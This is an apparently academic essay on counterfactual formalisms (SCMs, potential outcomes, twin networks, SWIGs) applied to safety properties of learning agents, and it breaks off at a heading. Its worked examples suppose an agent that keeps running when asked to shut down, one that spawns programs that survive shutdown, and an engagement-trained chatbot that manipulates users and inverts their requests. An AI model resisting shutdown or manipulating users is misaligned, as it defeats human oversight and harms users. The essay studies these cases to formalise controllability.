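# Which counterfactual formalisms can express safety properties of learning agents

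## Four ways to write what would have happened

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Much of what people want from an artificial agent takes this form. A chatbot is under its user's control if it would have shut down when asked, and this must be true even when nobody asks. A recommender system leaves its users' opinions alone if they would have held the same opinions without it. Safety properties are conditions like these on an agent's behaviour. They are hard to check because even a complete log of what the agent did records only one of the two courses of events being compared.

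Four notations are commonly used for such claims. Potential outcomes, which date back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974, give each possible treatment of a case its own outcome variable. Structural causal models, which Judea Pearl developed from older equation systems in genetics and econometrics, describe the mechanisms that produce the data. In 1994, Alexander Balke and Pearl introduced the twin network, a graph that joins two worlds. In 2013, Thomas Richardson and James Robins introduced the single-world intervention graph, which represents one altered world. The four have separate literatures but are closely related. According to Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020), in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, potential outcomes and structural equations yield the same causal model and differ mainly in which objects they start from.

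One example can introduce all four. A person may ask an agent to shut down. H=0 means the person asks, and H=1 means they don't; S=0 means the agent shuts down, and S=1 means it keeps running. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), the source of this coding, calls an agent obedient when P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, meaning it is certain to shut down if somebody sets H to 0. Suppose nobody asked yesterday and the agent ran all day. Would it have shut down if somebody had asked?

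### Structural causal models

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model, or SCM, as a set of background variables, a set of variables that the model explains, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The background variables, or noise, stand for whatever lies outside the model and varies from case to case. The paper notes that in many applications they represent individual units, such as patients, students or customers. In the shutdown example, the unit is one episode of the agent at work.

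The example needs two functions. The request depends on noise alone, H = E_H, where E_H is 0 in one episode out of ten. The agent's response depends on the request and on a second noise term, S = f(H, E_S), and E_S sorts episodes into three kinds:

| Kind of episode (value of E_S) | Probability | S if H=0 | S if H=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the request | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent runs on regardless | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
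| The agent stops regardless, say because it has finished its task | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

We also assume that E_H and E_S are independent, so people are equally likely to ask in every kind of episode. The values of these two noise terms determine everything else.

Intervening on a variable replaces its function with a constant. The intervention do(H=0) replaces H = E_H with H = 0 and leaves f and both noise distributions unchanged. Under this intervention, the agent shuts down in the first and third kinds of episode, so P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the agent is not obedient.

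That figure covers all episodes, but the question about yesterday concerns a particular episode that we already know something about. Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps.

1. *Update the noise* (Pearl's word is abduction). The facts are H=1 and S=1. They imply E_H = 1, and they rule out the episodes in which the agent stops regardless. The other two kinds had probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, which now become 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.
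2. *Intervene* (action). Replace the function for H by the constant 0. The value E_H = 1 stays in the model but no longer affects anything.
3. *Predict*. Run the altered model with the updated noise. If the agent follows requests, S=0; if it runs on regardless, S=1.

The probability that the agent would have stopped is therefore 0.75. It is lower than 0.8 because the 0.8 includes episodes in which the agent would have stopped anyway. The agent ran yesterday, so yesterday was not one of those.

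Bareinboim and colleagues arrange questions in three layers, which they match to seeing, doing and imagining. In the example, P(S=0 | H=0) belongs to seeing, P(S=0 | do(H=0)) to doing, and the 0.75 to imagining. The first two probabilities are both 0.8 only because the noise terms are independent. If a bad connection drove people to ask for a shutdown and also kept the agent from receiving the request, the agent would stop less often when people asked than when an experimenter imposed the request at random.

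The functions matter for the last layer. A table of conditional probabilities for S given H would be enough to predict the effect of asking, but it would not answer the question about yesterday. Several sets of functions are compatible with any such table, and Balke and Pearl (1994) pointed out in *Counterfactual Probabilities* that each set can give the counterfactual a different value.

### Potential outcomes

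The last two columns of the table already use the second notation. The potential outcome S_{H=0} is the value S would take in an episode if H were set to 0, and S_{H=1} is the value it would take if H were set to 1. Many statisticians write S(0) and S(1) instead. Every episode has both values, whichever request the person made. An episode of the first kind has the pair (0, 1), one of the second kind has (1, 1), and one of the third has (0, 0).

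Translating between the notations is mechanical. Shpitser and colleagues define a variable's noise term as the full list of its potential outcomes, and its function as the rule that looks up the right entry. E_S is then the pair (S_{H=0}, S_{H=1}). Obedience becomes P(S_{H=0}=0) = 1, and the question about yesterday becomes P(S_{H=0}=0 | H=1, S=1).

A rule called consistency ties these hypothetical variables to data: if H in fact equals h, then S equals S_{H=h}. In an episode where nobody asked, we therefore observe S_{H=1} but not S_{H=0}, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Consistency also shows that the question about yesterday involves both variables. Since H=1, observing S=1 means S_{H=1}=1, so the question is how S_{H=0} behaves among episodes where S_{H=1}=1.

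In an SCM, consistency follows from the functions, so it doesn't have to be assumed. *Counterfactual Graphical Models* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the argument. For any setting of the noise where H is 1 without intervention, the function for S receives the input 1. It would receive the same input if H were fixed at 1, so the output is the same. The argument does not depend on how the noise is distributed.

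With more variables, potential outcomes come out of one another by substitution. Suppose the agent displays a progress report R. The person reads it before deciding whether to ask, and the report also affects how the agent handles a request, since an agent in the middle of a delicate step may delay. The basic potential outcomes set every direct cause of a variable: H_{R=r} for the request, and S_{H=h, R=r} for the response. To find what the agent would have done with a blank report, let the person react to the blank report and pass the reaction on:

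S_{R=blank} = S_{H=h, R=blank}, where h is the value of H_{R=blank}.

The same device yields a stranger quantity. Leave the actual report in place, but give the agent the request that the person would have made after a blank one. The result, S_{H_{R=blank}}, is a nested counterfactual: the intervention sets H to a value that H would have had under another intervention. Correa and Bareinboim show how to take the nesting apart. Wherever H_{R=blank} equals h, setting H to H_{R=blank} is the same as setting it to h, so

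P(S_{H_{R=blank}} = 0) = Σ_h P(S_{H=h} = 0, H_{R=blank} = h).

Each term on the right is a joint probability across two altered worlds, one with H fixed and the other with R fixed. A nested counterfactual is a claim about two worlds at once, even though the formula on the left looks like it describes a single outcome.

The meaning of H after an intervention depends on the notation, which causes a good deal of confusion. In Pearl's notation, after do(H=0), H stands for the imposed value, 0. In the potential-outcome notation that Shpitser and colleagues use, H keeps its natural value, the one it would have had without intervention, and only variables downstream of the intervention get new names. They connect this with an experiment in which one first learns what the person was about to do and overrides it an instant later.

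### Twin networks and graphs of several worlds

The three steps of Pearl's calculation fit into one picture. The recipe in Ferreira (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning*, a set of teaching slides, is to draw the graph of the actual world, draw it again for the altered world, let the two copies share their noise variables, and delete the arrows that lead into the variable under intervention. For the shutdown example this gives:

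```
actual world:    E_H → H → S       ← E_S
altered world:         0 → S_{H=0} ← E_S   (the same E_S)
```

Only the shared E_S connects the two worlds. Conditioning on H=1 and S=1 in the upper row changes the probabilities of E_S, which is the noise update of the first step, and this in turn changes the probabilities of S_{H=0} in the lower row. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) works through a network with two yes-or-no variables in this way. It cautions that the arrows show which variables depend on which, but not that S and S_{H=0} come from the same function, so one still needs the table to obtain 0.75.

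We can read independence from the graph alone, using a rule called d-separation. The rule applies to every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Where two arrows meet head to head, the path is closed unless we condition on the variable where they meet or on something downstream of it. At any other intermediate variable, the path is open unless we condition on that variable. Two variables with no open path between them are independent.

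In a twin network this rule is sound but misses some independences. We can see this by putting the progress report R back into the example and adding the task T, which, together with some noise, determines what the report contains. The arrows are T → R, R → H, R → S and H → S. The twin network for the intervention H=0 contains T and R in the actual world and second copies, T* and R*, in the altered one. The graph suggests that T and S_{H=0} are dependent given R, because a path runs from T through its noise to T*, then to R* and S_{H=0}, and conditioning on R does not block it. But the request H comes after the report and cannot change it, so R* and R are the same variable. Conditioning on R therefore fixes R* too, which blocks the path and makes T and S_{H=0} independent given R. Shpitser and colleagues give an example with this structure in their appendix.

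The remedy is to merge the duplicates. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl (2007) state that two nodes are the same variable, and so can be merged, if they have the same function and noise, and if each of their corresponding parents is either shared or has the same value in both worlds, whether by observation or by intervention. Merging proceeds from the top of the graph down because the test for a node depends on its parents. In the example, T* merges with T, and then R* merges with R. S does not merge with S_{H=0} because its parent H is 1 in one world and 0 in the other.

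Merging, which applies consistency to a graph, can also expose a contradiction. Suppose we want the probability that nobody made a request, that the agent kept running, and that it would have stopped if H had been set to 1. S and S_{H=1} now have the same parents with the same values, so they are one variable. It can't have two values at once, so the probability is zero.

A twin network represents only two worlds, but some questions involve more. For example, how likely is it that the agent would have stopped if asked, given that nobody asked and that it would have stopped if the report had been blank? This question involves the actual world, a world with H=0 and a world with a blank report. Shpitser and Pearl describe a parallel worlds graph, which extends the twin network to one copy of the model for each world, with the same noise feeding every copy. They then merge duplicate nodes, keep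 only the variables in the question and their ancestors, and call the result a counterfactual graph.

Correa and Bareinboim later found a smaller construction, the ancestral multi-world network. They first remove from each variable the interventions that cannot affect it, so that T_{H=0} becomes T, and then draw only the variables in the question and their ancestors. The computation needed grows in proportion to the size of the original graph times the number of worlds. They prove that d-separation on this network is complete, meaning that if it does not imply an independence, some model with the same causal diagram violates that independence.

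### Single-world intervention graphs

Richardson and Robins took another route and kept to one world. To build a single-world intervention graph, or SWIG, for the intervention H=0, split the node H in two. One half is random. It keeps the name H, stands for the natural value, and inherits all arrows that led into the old node. The other half is fixed at 0 and inherits all arrows that led out. Then rename everything downstream of the fixed half as a potential outcome:

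```
H  |  0 → S_{H=0}
```

No arrow crosses the bar between the two halves, so the request the agent receives doesn't depend on what the person was about to do. Bartels (2026), in *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions*, treats the halves as two variables, the target of the intervention and the intervention itself. They always have the same value when nobody intervenes but can differ when somebody does. Consistency then means that the intervened distribution agrees with the observed one wherever the two values match.

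Splitting H lets the graph express statements that combine what people did with what the agent would have done. With the report included, the graph keeps the arrows R → H and R → S_{H=0}, and the only path between H and S_{H=0} runs through R. Conditioning on R blocks that path. So among episodes with the same report, whether the person asked is independent of how the agent would have responded to a request. This independence is what allows records of real requests to substitute for an experiment. It is hard to state on Pearl's graph of an intervention, which keeps only the imposed half of H. The SWIG is also less cluttered than a twin network, because the task and the report, which the intervention does not affect, each appear only once.

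The SWIG for the intervention H=0 contains T, R, the natural value H, and S_{H=0}. It can therefore express P(S_{H=0}=0 | H=1), the probability that the agent would have stopped if asked, among episodes in which nobody asked. In the numerical example this is 0.8, because E_H and E_S are independent. The graph does not contain S_{H=1}, so it also lacks the outcome that the agent actually produced in an episode where H was 1, since by consistency that outcome is S_{H=1}. The question about yesterday, P(S_{H=0}=0 | H=1, S=1), conditions on this outcome, so the graph cannot express it. A second SWIG for the intervention H=1 would contain S_{H=1}, but nothing links the two graphs, and neither contains the joint distribution of S_{H=0} and S_{H=1}.

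The gap between 0.8 and 0.75 reflects a difference between two kinds of claim. A single-world claim uses only variables, including natural values, that belong to one consistent set of interventions. A cross-world claim concerns the joint values of outcomes under conflicting interventions on the same case. The same English sentence, such as "it would have stopped if asked", can express either kind, and adding that the agent in fact kept running is enough to turn a single-world claim into a cross-world one. Ferreira's examples of what a SWIG cannot represent are cross-world: the effect of a treatment among people who would die without it, and the natural direct effect, a comparison that uses nested counterfactuals.

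### Graphs with decisions in them

So far we have treated the agent's behaviour as one more function with some noise. For a learning agent, this leaves out that training chooses the behaviour to serve some objective. Influence diagrams, an older tool from decision analysis, can represent that choice because they divide the nodes of a graph into chance, decision and utility nodes. They are enough for finding a good decision, but Heckerman and Shachter (1995) observed in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that they are not enough for counterfactuals.

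A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with decision and utility nodes. An arrow into a decision means that the agent can observe the variable at the arrow's tail when it decides, and any other arrow means direct causation. Adding functions and noise turns the diagram into a structural causal influence model (SCIM). *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a SCIM as a structural causal model (SCM) in which the decision variables have no functions, together with lists of the utility variables and of what each decision can take into account. A policy supplies the missing functions, one decision rule for each decision. The model is then an ordinary SCM, and interventions and counterfactuals have their usual meaning.

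In the shutdown example, the graph is H → S → U, where S is a decision that observes H. The utility is U = S, so the agent gets one point for every episode in which it keeps running. The rule "S = H" gives an obedient agent with an expected utility of 0.9, because nobody asks it to stop in nine episodes out of ten. The rule "S = 1" gives an agent that never stops, with an expected utility of 1. A rule can also use its own noise. Mixing the three kinds of episode with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 reproduces the table, with an expected utility of 0.74. The policy that maximises utility is "S = 1", and under it S_{H=0} = 1 in every episode.

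The diagram is the same in all three cases, so a counterfactual about an agent's response is incomplete until we specify the agent's policy. A claim about what an objective encourages is a claim about the policies that score best on it. Unlike this sketch, Carey and Everitt's own model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown S, so it can also cover an agent that tries to stop and fails, for instance because it has started other programs that keep running without it.

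### Notation and assumption

Potential outcomes require few assumptions. Writing S_{H=0} assumes consistency and that each episode has a definite answer to what the agent would have done if asked. It does not imply anything about how often that answer is 0, whether people ask more in some kinds of episode than in others, or how S_{H=0} and S_{H=1} are related. Anyone who wants such a premise has to state it separately. For example, the premise that H is independent of S_{H=0} and of S_{H=1} would be reasonable if a coin flip decided the request, but doubtful if an anxious user did.

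Drawing a graph means making assumptions, most of them by leaving out arrows. If there is no arrow from the request back to the report, the report cannot depend on the request. If R is the only common cause of H and S, nothing else links people's reasons for asking to the agent's readiness to stop.

A fully specified SCM requires still stronger assumptions. The table above fixes the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and gives probability zero to a fourth kind of episode that the notation allows, with the pair (1, 0), in which the agent does the opposite of what the person wants. The answer of 0.75 depends on that zero. The added strength comes from the modeller's assumptions about the noise. Shpitser and colleagues regard structural equations without any such assumptions as conceptually equivalent to potential outcomes. Models with stronger constraints can express more but, as Yang and Bareinboim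 put it, tend to have "lower empirical falsifiability".

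## What experiments leave undecided about two worlds

The 0.75 in the shutdown example assumes that the agent never does the opposite of what the person wants. Experiments on requests and shutdowns cannot establish this assumption, and without it the same results are compatible with any value from 0.75 to 1.

Two agents with rounder numbers show how this happens. Each shuts down in 90% of its runs when somebody asks and in 10% when nobody does, where a run is one episode of the agent at work. They differ in the mix of runs that produces these figures:

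| Kind of run | S if H=0 (asked) | S if H=1 (not asked) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | 0 | 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Always stops | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Never stops | 1 | 1 | 0% | 10% |
| Contrary | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% |

In both models the request is independent of the kind of run, as it would be if a coin flip decided it. In model A, the agent stops in the obeying runs when asked and in the contrary runs when not asked. In model B, it stops in the obeying runs when asked, and in the always-stopping runs whether asked or not. Both agents stop 90% of the time when asked and 10% of the time when not asked, so an experimenter who sets H and records S gets the same frequencies from both, however many runs the experiment has.

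The two models differ on the runs in which somebody asked the agent to stop and it kept going. In model A these runs are all contrary, so all of them would have stopped if nobody had asked. In model B they are all runs that never stop, so none of them would have. In symbols, P(S_{H=1}=0 | H=0, S=1) is 1 in model A and 0 in model B. This difference would help an engineer find the cause of the failures. If the request itself kept the agent running, something in the agent reacts against requests, but if the request made no difference, a broken channel is a more likely cause.

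A coupling is a choice of how outcomes in two worlds go together when we know only the distribution in each world. Models A and B are two couplings of the same pair of distributions. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, constructs a similar case for a medical trial in which a dose between 0 and 10 affects a health score. In one SCM, a patient who scores below average at one dose scores below average by the same amount at every dose. In the other, a patient's deviation from the average changes sign above dose 5. Both models give the same distribution of scores at each dose. But for Alice, who took dose 4 and scored 5, the first model implies a score of 6.9 at dose 6 and the second implies 12.6. De Lara calls such a choice arbitrary and unfalsifiable, and points out that modellers can make it without noticing. Adding a noise term to the average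 effect commits them to the first coupling.

### How much the two percentages settle

The experiment does restrict the mix of runs. Write a for P(S_{H=0}=0), here 0.9, and b for P(S_{H=1}=0), here 0.1. Obeying runs and runs that always stop together make up a. Contrary runs and runs that always stop together make up b. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

P(obeying) − P(contrary) = a − b = 0.8.

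The share of contrary runs cannot be negative, so at least 80% of runs obey. An obeying run stops when asked and keeps going when not asked, so the share of obeying runs can exceed neither a nor 1 − b, both of which are 0.9. In general,

max(0, a − b) ≤ P(obeying) ≤ min(a, 1 − b).

Obeying runs therefore make up 80% to 90% of the total, and contrary runs make up 0% to 10%. Model A is at one end of each range, and model B is at the other.

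*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives this formula by treating the unknown shares as variables in a linear program, with the measured frequencies as constraints. Its bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions. The paper also gives bounds for questions about runs with a known outcome. In the example, the share of failures that would have stopped unasked can be anything from 0% to 100%, so the experiment doesn't narrow it at all. The bounds are tighter for a question like the one about yesterday. Of the runs in which nobody asked and the agent kept going, between 89% and 100% would have stopped if asked.

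The width of the range for obeying runs is the smallest of a, 1 − a, b and 1 − b, so it is zero when an outcome is certain in one of the worlds. If the agent always stops when asked, as Carey and Everitt's obedience requires, S_{H=0} is 0 in every run, and the outcomes in the two worlds can be combined in only one way. The share of obeying runs is then exactly 1 − b, and there are no contrary runs. Requiring certainty can therefore remove an ambiguity that remains when a safety property requires only 90%. However, a finite test can only show that failures are rarer than some rate.

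Suppose engineers raise the rate at which the agent stops when asked from 90% to 99.9%, and it still stops in 10% of runs when nobody asks. Obeying runs, in which the agent would stop if asked but not otherwise, now make up between 89.9% and 90% of the total. But the experiment still doesn't determine why the agent keeps going in the one run in a thousand where it is asked to stop. It may be contrary, and would have stopped if nobody had asked, or it may simply ignore requests.

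Further assumptions can settle which model is right. One is monotonicity, Tian and Pearl's name for the premise that there are no contrary runs. If it holds, exactly 80% of runs obey, and only model B is possible. Data can refute monotonicity, for instance if requests make shutdowns rarer overall, but cannot confirm it here, because model A violates it and still passes every such check. A causal graph with more variables may also narrow the bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does this by excluding couplings that conflict with known causal structure.

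### Three grades of claim

The examples so far suggest sorting claims by what it would take to check them.

| Claim | Grade | Model A | Model B | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops if asked | Intervention only | 90% | 90% | Randomised requests |
| Where somebody asked, the agent would have stopped unasked | Single-world, with a natural value | 10% | 10% | Intercepted requests |
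| Where somebody asked and the agent kept going, it would have stopped unasked | Cross-world | 100% | 0% | No experiment on H and S alone |

The claim in the middle row, P(S_{H=1}=0 | H=0), combines what the person did, H=0, with what the agent would have done if H had been 1. Pearl's do-notation cannot express this claim, because H cannot be 0 after do(H=1). It therefore belongs to Pearl's third layer, imagining, where a formula may mix variables from models altered in different ways.

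A single course of events can nevertheless contain both parts of the claim. The person decides to ask, something intercepts the request, and the agent responds to the silence. A SWIG for the intervention H=1 shows this sequence. Shpitser and colleagues use such graphs to reformulate Pearl's rules for calculating the effects of interventions. Their version is strictly stronger because it also yields equalities that do-notation cannot express.

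For software, the experiment could use a program between the user and the agent that logs each request to stop and, in some runs, withholds it. The agent must have no other sign that the user wants it to stop, such as an earlier angry message, or the log will not isolate the effect of the request.

When H has only two values, ordinary records can replace the interception. By consistency, the runs that would stop unasked consist of those that nobody interrupted and that did stop, and those where somebody asked. So

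P(S_{H=1}=0, H=0) = P(S_{H=1}=0) − P(S=0, H=1).

The first term on the right comes from an experiment, and the second comes from records of normal use. Suppose the experiment gives the same 90% and 10% as before. In the records, users ask in half of all runs, and the agent keeps going in a tenth of these. It stops in a fifth of the runs where nobody asks, which is 10% of all runs. The difference is then 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so nobody asked in any of the runs where the agent would have stopped without being asked.

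This calculation also settles the cross-world question. If no run with a request would have stopped unasked, none of the failures would have either. Model A cannot produce these records, since all its failures are contrary runs. Model B can, if users happen to ask only in certain kinds of run. Some other mixes with up to 5% contrary runs can too, provided that nobody asked in any of the contrary runs. Combining two sources of data can thus settle questions that neither source settles alone, as Tian and Pearl stress. But the example works only because users' requests were not random. If a coin flip had decided them, the records would have repeated the experiment and added no new information.

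### What independent noise adds

Users of SCMs often assume that the noise terms of different variables are independent, which has easily missed consequences for pairs of worlds. In the version of the example with the progress report R, which affects both H and S, the report can be either full or blank.

Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, compare two models for graphs of this shape. The weaker one, which Robins introduced in 1986, has the forbidding name of finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph, or FFRCISTG. For each report r and request h, it assumes that the three variables

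R, H_{R=r} and S_{R=r, H=h}

are independent. The report has the same value r throughout, so each assumption concerns one altered world. An experimenter could in principle test it by observing natural values and then intervening. SWIGs depict this model.

An SCM with independent noise makes the same assumptions and also requires H_{R=blank} to be independent of S_{R=full, H=h}, although no run can have a report that is both blank and full. This cross-world independence follows from the equations, because H_{R=blank} depends only on the noise of H, and S_{R=full, H=h} depends only on the noise of S.

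The extra assumption matters for nested counterfactuals. Suppose we want the probability that the agent would stop if it had the full report but received the request that the person would have made after a blank one:

P(S_{R=full, H_{R=blank}} = 0) = Σ_h P(S_{R=full, H=h} = 0, H_{R=blank} = h).

Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, explain that cross-world independence lets us replace each joint probability on the right with a product of two probabilities that experiments can measure. Suppose the agent with a full report stops in 90% of runs when asked and 10% when not, and half of all people ask after a blank report. The products then sum to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

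Without cross-world independence, any value from 0.4 to 0.6 is possible. The value is 0.6 if the people who would ask after a blank report are always those whose requests the agent would heed, and all the runs that would stop unasked involve the other people. It is 0.4 if the pairing is reversed. Both pairings can satisfy all the single-world assumptions, so no experiment on R, H and S can distinguish them. Cross-world independence can also fail in a more ordinary way, when the report affects a common cause of H and S. For example, a long report might slow the network, and the delay might affect both the person's patience and the agent's handling of requests.

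Independent noise adds many assumptions to the single-world ones. With three yes-or-no variables there are seven basic potential outcomes: one for R, two for H and four for S. Their joint distribution has 127 free parameters. The single-world assumptions leave 113 of them free, and independent noise leaves 19. Shpitser and colleagues report this difference of 94, which rises to 32,423 for four variables. One can write the single-world model with the same equations and weaker conditions on the noise, and authors disagree on whether the term SCM implies independent noise.

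Even assuming independent noise does not distinguish model A from model B, because H is independent of the kind of run in both. The noise term for S contains both potential outcomes, S_{H=0} and S_{H=1}, and independence between the noise terms of different variables does not determine their joint distribution.

Sometimes a new experiment can replace the cross-world assumption. Breum and colleagues discuss treatments with two components that each act along only one route. In the shutdown example, the person and the agent could receive separate copies of the report. Showing the person a blank copy and the agent a full one would produce the response that the nested formula describes, as long as the person's copy affects the agent only through the request. The claim about the two copies needs only an intervention, although the claim about the original variables remains cross-world.

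### What the formalisms can derive

Switching between potential outcomes and SCMs might change the answers if the two had different built-in assumptions. In *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, Ibeling and Icard (2023) prove when this happens. They start with a bare potential-outcome model, which consists of a set of units, a probability for each unit, and a value for each unit's potential outcomes. At this stage, the only constraint on a unit's values is that an intervention must succeed in setting its own variable.

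An SCM can represent such a model exactly when the list can be extended to all possible interventions while obeying two rules. Under *composition*, forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. If a blank report would lead the person to ask and the agent to stop, then a blank report together with an imposed request must also make the agent stop. Consistency is the special case with no other intervention. *Reversibility*, which concerns feedback, requires that if forcing Z to z makes Y equal y, and forcing Y to y makes Z equal z, then Y equals y when neither is forced. Potential-outcome models are therefore more general, but those that follow both rules and cover every intervention describe the same counterfactual distributions as SCMs.

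A sensible model can break these rules if it gives two different kinds of request the same value. For example, H=0 might cover both a polite message and a command from the operator's console. In one run, the user sent a polite message and the agent kept going. The experimenter sets H=0 with the console command, which would have stopped the agent. In the coarse model this run has H=0, S=1 and S_{H=0}=0, which violates consistency. Distinguishing the two types of request removes the contradiction. Ibeling and Icard prove that every potential-outcome model, however badly it breaks the rules, is a coarse description of some finer model that an SCM can represent, so this kind of explanation is always available. An apparent failure of consistency when testing an agent is therefore a reason to check whether the test request and real requests are the same thing.

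The rules are easy to use without noticing. Ibeling and Icard examine a standard result on trials in which some people ignore their assigned treatment. Researchers use it to estimate the average effect among people who would comply with either assignment. The usual proof assumes that nobody does the opposite of their assignment, and that the assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment. Ibeling and Icard construct models that satisfy both conditions and give the same averages in a trial of assignments, yet the effect among compliers ranges from 0.5 to 0.75 across these models. The proof needs a further premise, which follows from composition and was originally treated as notation.

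Graphs add two kinds of premise. The first is that a variable's potential outcomes depend only on the settings of its direct causes, and the second is that the potential outcomes of variables without shared noise are independent, even across worlds. Ibeling and Icard prove that these premises, together with the rules for SCMs, yield every counterfactual consequence of the graph, including inequalities. Their completeness proof requires that variables with shared noise fall into separate groups in which every pair shares noise. They also recast an earlier theorem on SWIGs as a completeness result in the same formal language.

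The graph H → S meets this condition, so no graphical argument could separate model A from model B. Ibeling and Icard also observe that no graph containing the relevant arrow implies monotonicity. Someone who wants to exclude contrary runs has to justify this from knowledge of how the agent works.

### Dawid's objection and the replies

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that most causal questions should be answered without comparing two worlds. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2020) treats causal inference as a way to help someone make a decision. The agent's response remains a single variable S, and an indicator F records whether somebody imposes a request, somebody blocks requests, or users do as they please. Each of these regimes has its own distribution of S. To choose an action, we calculate the expected loss under each available regime and pick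 the regime with the smallest. Models A and B agree on the distribution of S under every regime, so they recommend the same action whatever the losses are. Dawid calls these distributions hypothetical because they concern a new case and contradict no known fact.

Dawid's argument is convincing for someone deciding whether to send a request, but an engineer who asks why the agent kept going yesterday has a different question. *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2000) defends such questions against an earlier version of the argument. Pearl compares "Will it help if I take aspirin?" with "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" The second question conditions on an outcome that the treatment may have affected, and Pearl challenges Dawid to express it without counterfactuals. Pearl argues that refusing to ask it is like banning division to avoid dividing by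 zero.

Pearl also argues that the aspirin question can be tested. If people's relevant characteristics stay the same, researchers could follow them through many headaches and see whether those whom aspirin seemed to help once benefit more than average the next time. A similar test of the two agents depends on the same condition. If the kind of run is a lasting trait of each installed copy, we can take the copies that kept going when asked and leave them alone next time. All of them stop in model A, and none do in model B. If each run draws its kind afresh, 10% stop in both models, and we learn nothing about the earlier failure from repeating the test. Unlike a doctor, a programmer can replay an agent with the same random numbers, but the design of the sampler then determines whether the result is model A or model B.

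Pearl argues more generally that relying on untestable assumptions is harmless if the conclusion has no practical consequences, and that any consequences it does have will reveal whether the assumptions were right. The second claim seems too strong, because a finding that the request caused the failure may decide who pays for the damage without leading to any observation that could prove the finding wrong. De Lara takes a middle position, accepting that such assumptions are unfalsifiable but arguing that people need a clear way to state which ones they have chosen, because concepts like harm and individual fairness depend on them.

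The dispute resumed two decades later. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, grants that Dawid's framework can handle interventions but objects that it excludes the third layer, including personalised decisions and the causes of observed effects. Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality: Response to Pearl*, answers that SCMs are unnecessary for the first two layers and suffer from "unresolvable ambiguities" on the third. Dawid also asks why the noise terms, and only those, should be the same in parallel worlds. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls the approach of Pearl and others to personalised treatment "dangerously misguided".

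Part of the disagreement is older than causal statistics. Philosophers use the term "conditional excluded middle" for the premise that each run has a definite answer to what the agent would have done. *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference* (2024) notes that Dawid's objection closely resembles David Lewis's 1973 criticism of Robert Stalnaker, who had accepted the principle. It interprets Pearl's reply as the beginning of an argument that the principle is justified by the success of the theories that use it. That argument supports having a definite pair of outcomes for each run, but it does not help to choose between the pairs in model A and those in model B.

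In practice, Dawid's decision-theoretic approach and SWIGs have much in common. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, show that a slightly revised version of Dawid's theory has the same structure as SWIGs. Dawid's 2020 paper includes an intention-to-treat variable, the treatment a person would receive if nobody intervened, which is the same as the natural value in a SWIG. The joint distribution of H and S_{H=1} in a SWIG corresponds to the joint distribution of the intended request and S in the regime that blocks requests.

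Dawid ultimately wants to remove the intention-to-treat variable, and Richardson and Robins argue for keeping it. Without it, the decision-theoretic language cannot express the middle grade of claim, such as how the agent would have behaved if nobody had asked, in the runs where somebody did. It also cannot distinguish a sound experiment from one whose results match the observational data for some other reason. Richardson and Robins imagine a dietary supplement company whose customers have low cholesterol, perhaps for unrelated reasons. The company hires a testing firm, which adjusts its measuring software until the trial agrees with the customer data. The outcome for each treatment then has the same distribution in both regimes, just as it would if the customer data had been free of confounding.

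The translation covers only single-world claims. Dawid's framework does not require the distributions for different regimes to share a probability space, so it has no counterpart to the joint distribution of S_{H=0} and S_{H=1}. Models A and B differ only in that joint distribution.

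## A chatbot that must shut down when asked

Most of Carey and Everitt's conditions for a controllable agent do not depend on the joint distribution that separates model A from model B. In *Human Control* they state the conditions for a *shutdown problem*, in which an agent makes two decisions. The first, D1, may influence whether a person asks for a shutdown. The person then asks (H=0) or doesn't (H=1), and the agent decides whether to comply or carry on (D2). S indicates whether the agent and any other agents it has created have really shut down. U is the person's utility, or how good the outcome is for them, where 0 is neutral. A policy is *beneficial* if E[U] ≥ 0.

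Their running example is a chatbot whose developers train it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half of all users value the conversation (L=1) and half would be better off without it (L=0). The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user (M=1) or not (M=0). Left alone, users ask for a shutdown exactly when the conversation is bad for them, and manipulated users do the reverse. The chatbot then sees the request and chooses O, where 0 means stop. In the equations that Carey gives,

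H = L if M=0, and H = 1 − L if M=1;
S = O;
U = S(2L − 1).

So continuing the conversation is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to a user who doesn't, and shutting down is worth 0 to both.

Under the policy "respect and obey", the chatbot sets M=0 and O=H. It keeps talking only to users who value the conversation, so E[U] = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Under "manipulate and invert", it sets M=1 and O = 1 − H. The two reversals cancel, so every user gets the same outcome as before and E[U] is again ½. Any complaint about the second chatbot must therefore concern what it would have done in other circumstances.

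### Obedience in the logs and under intervention

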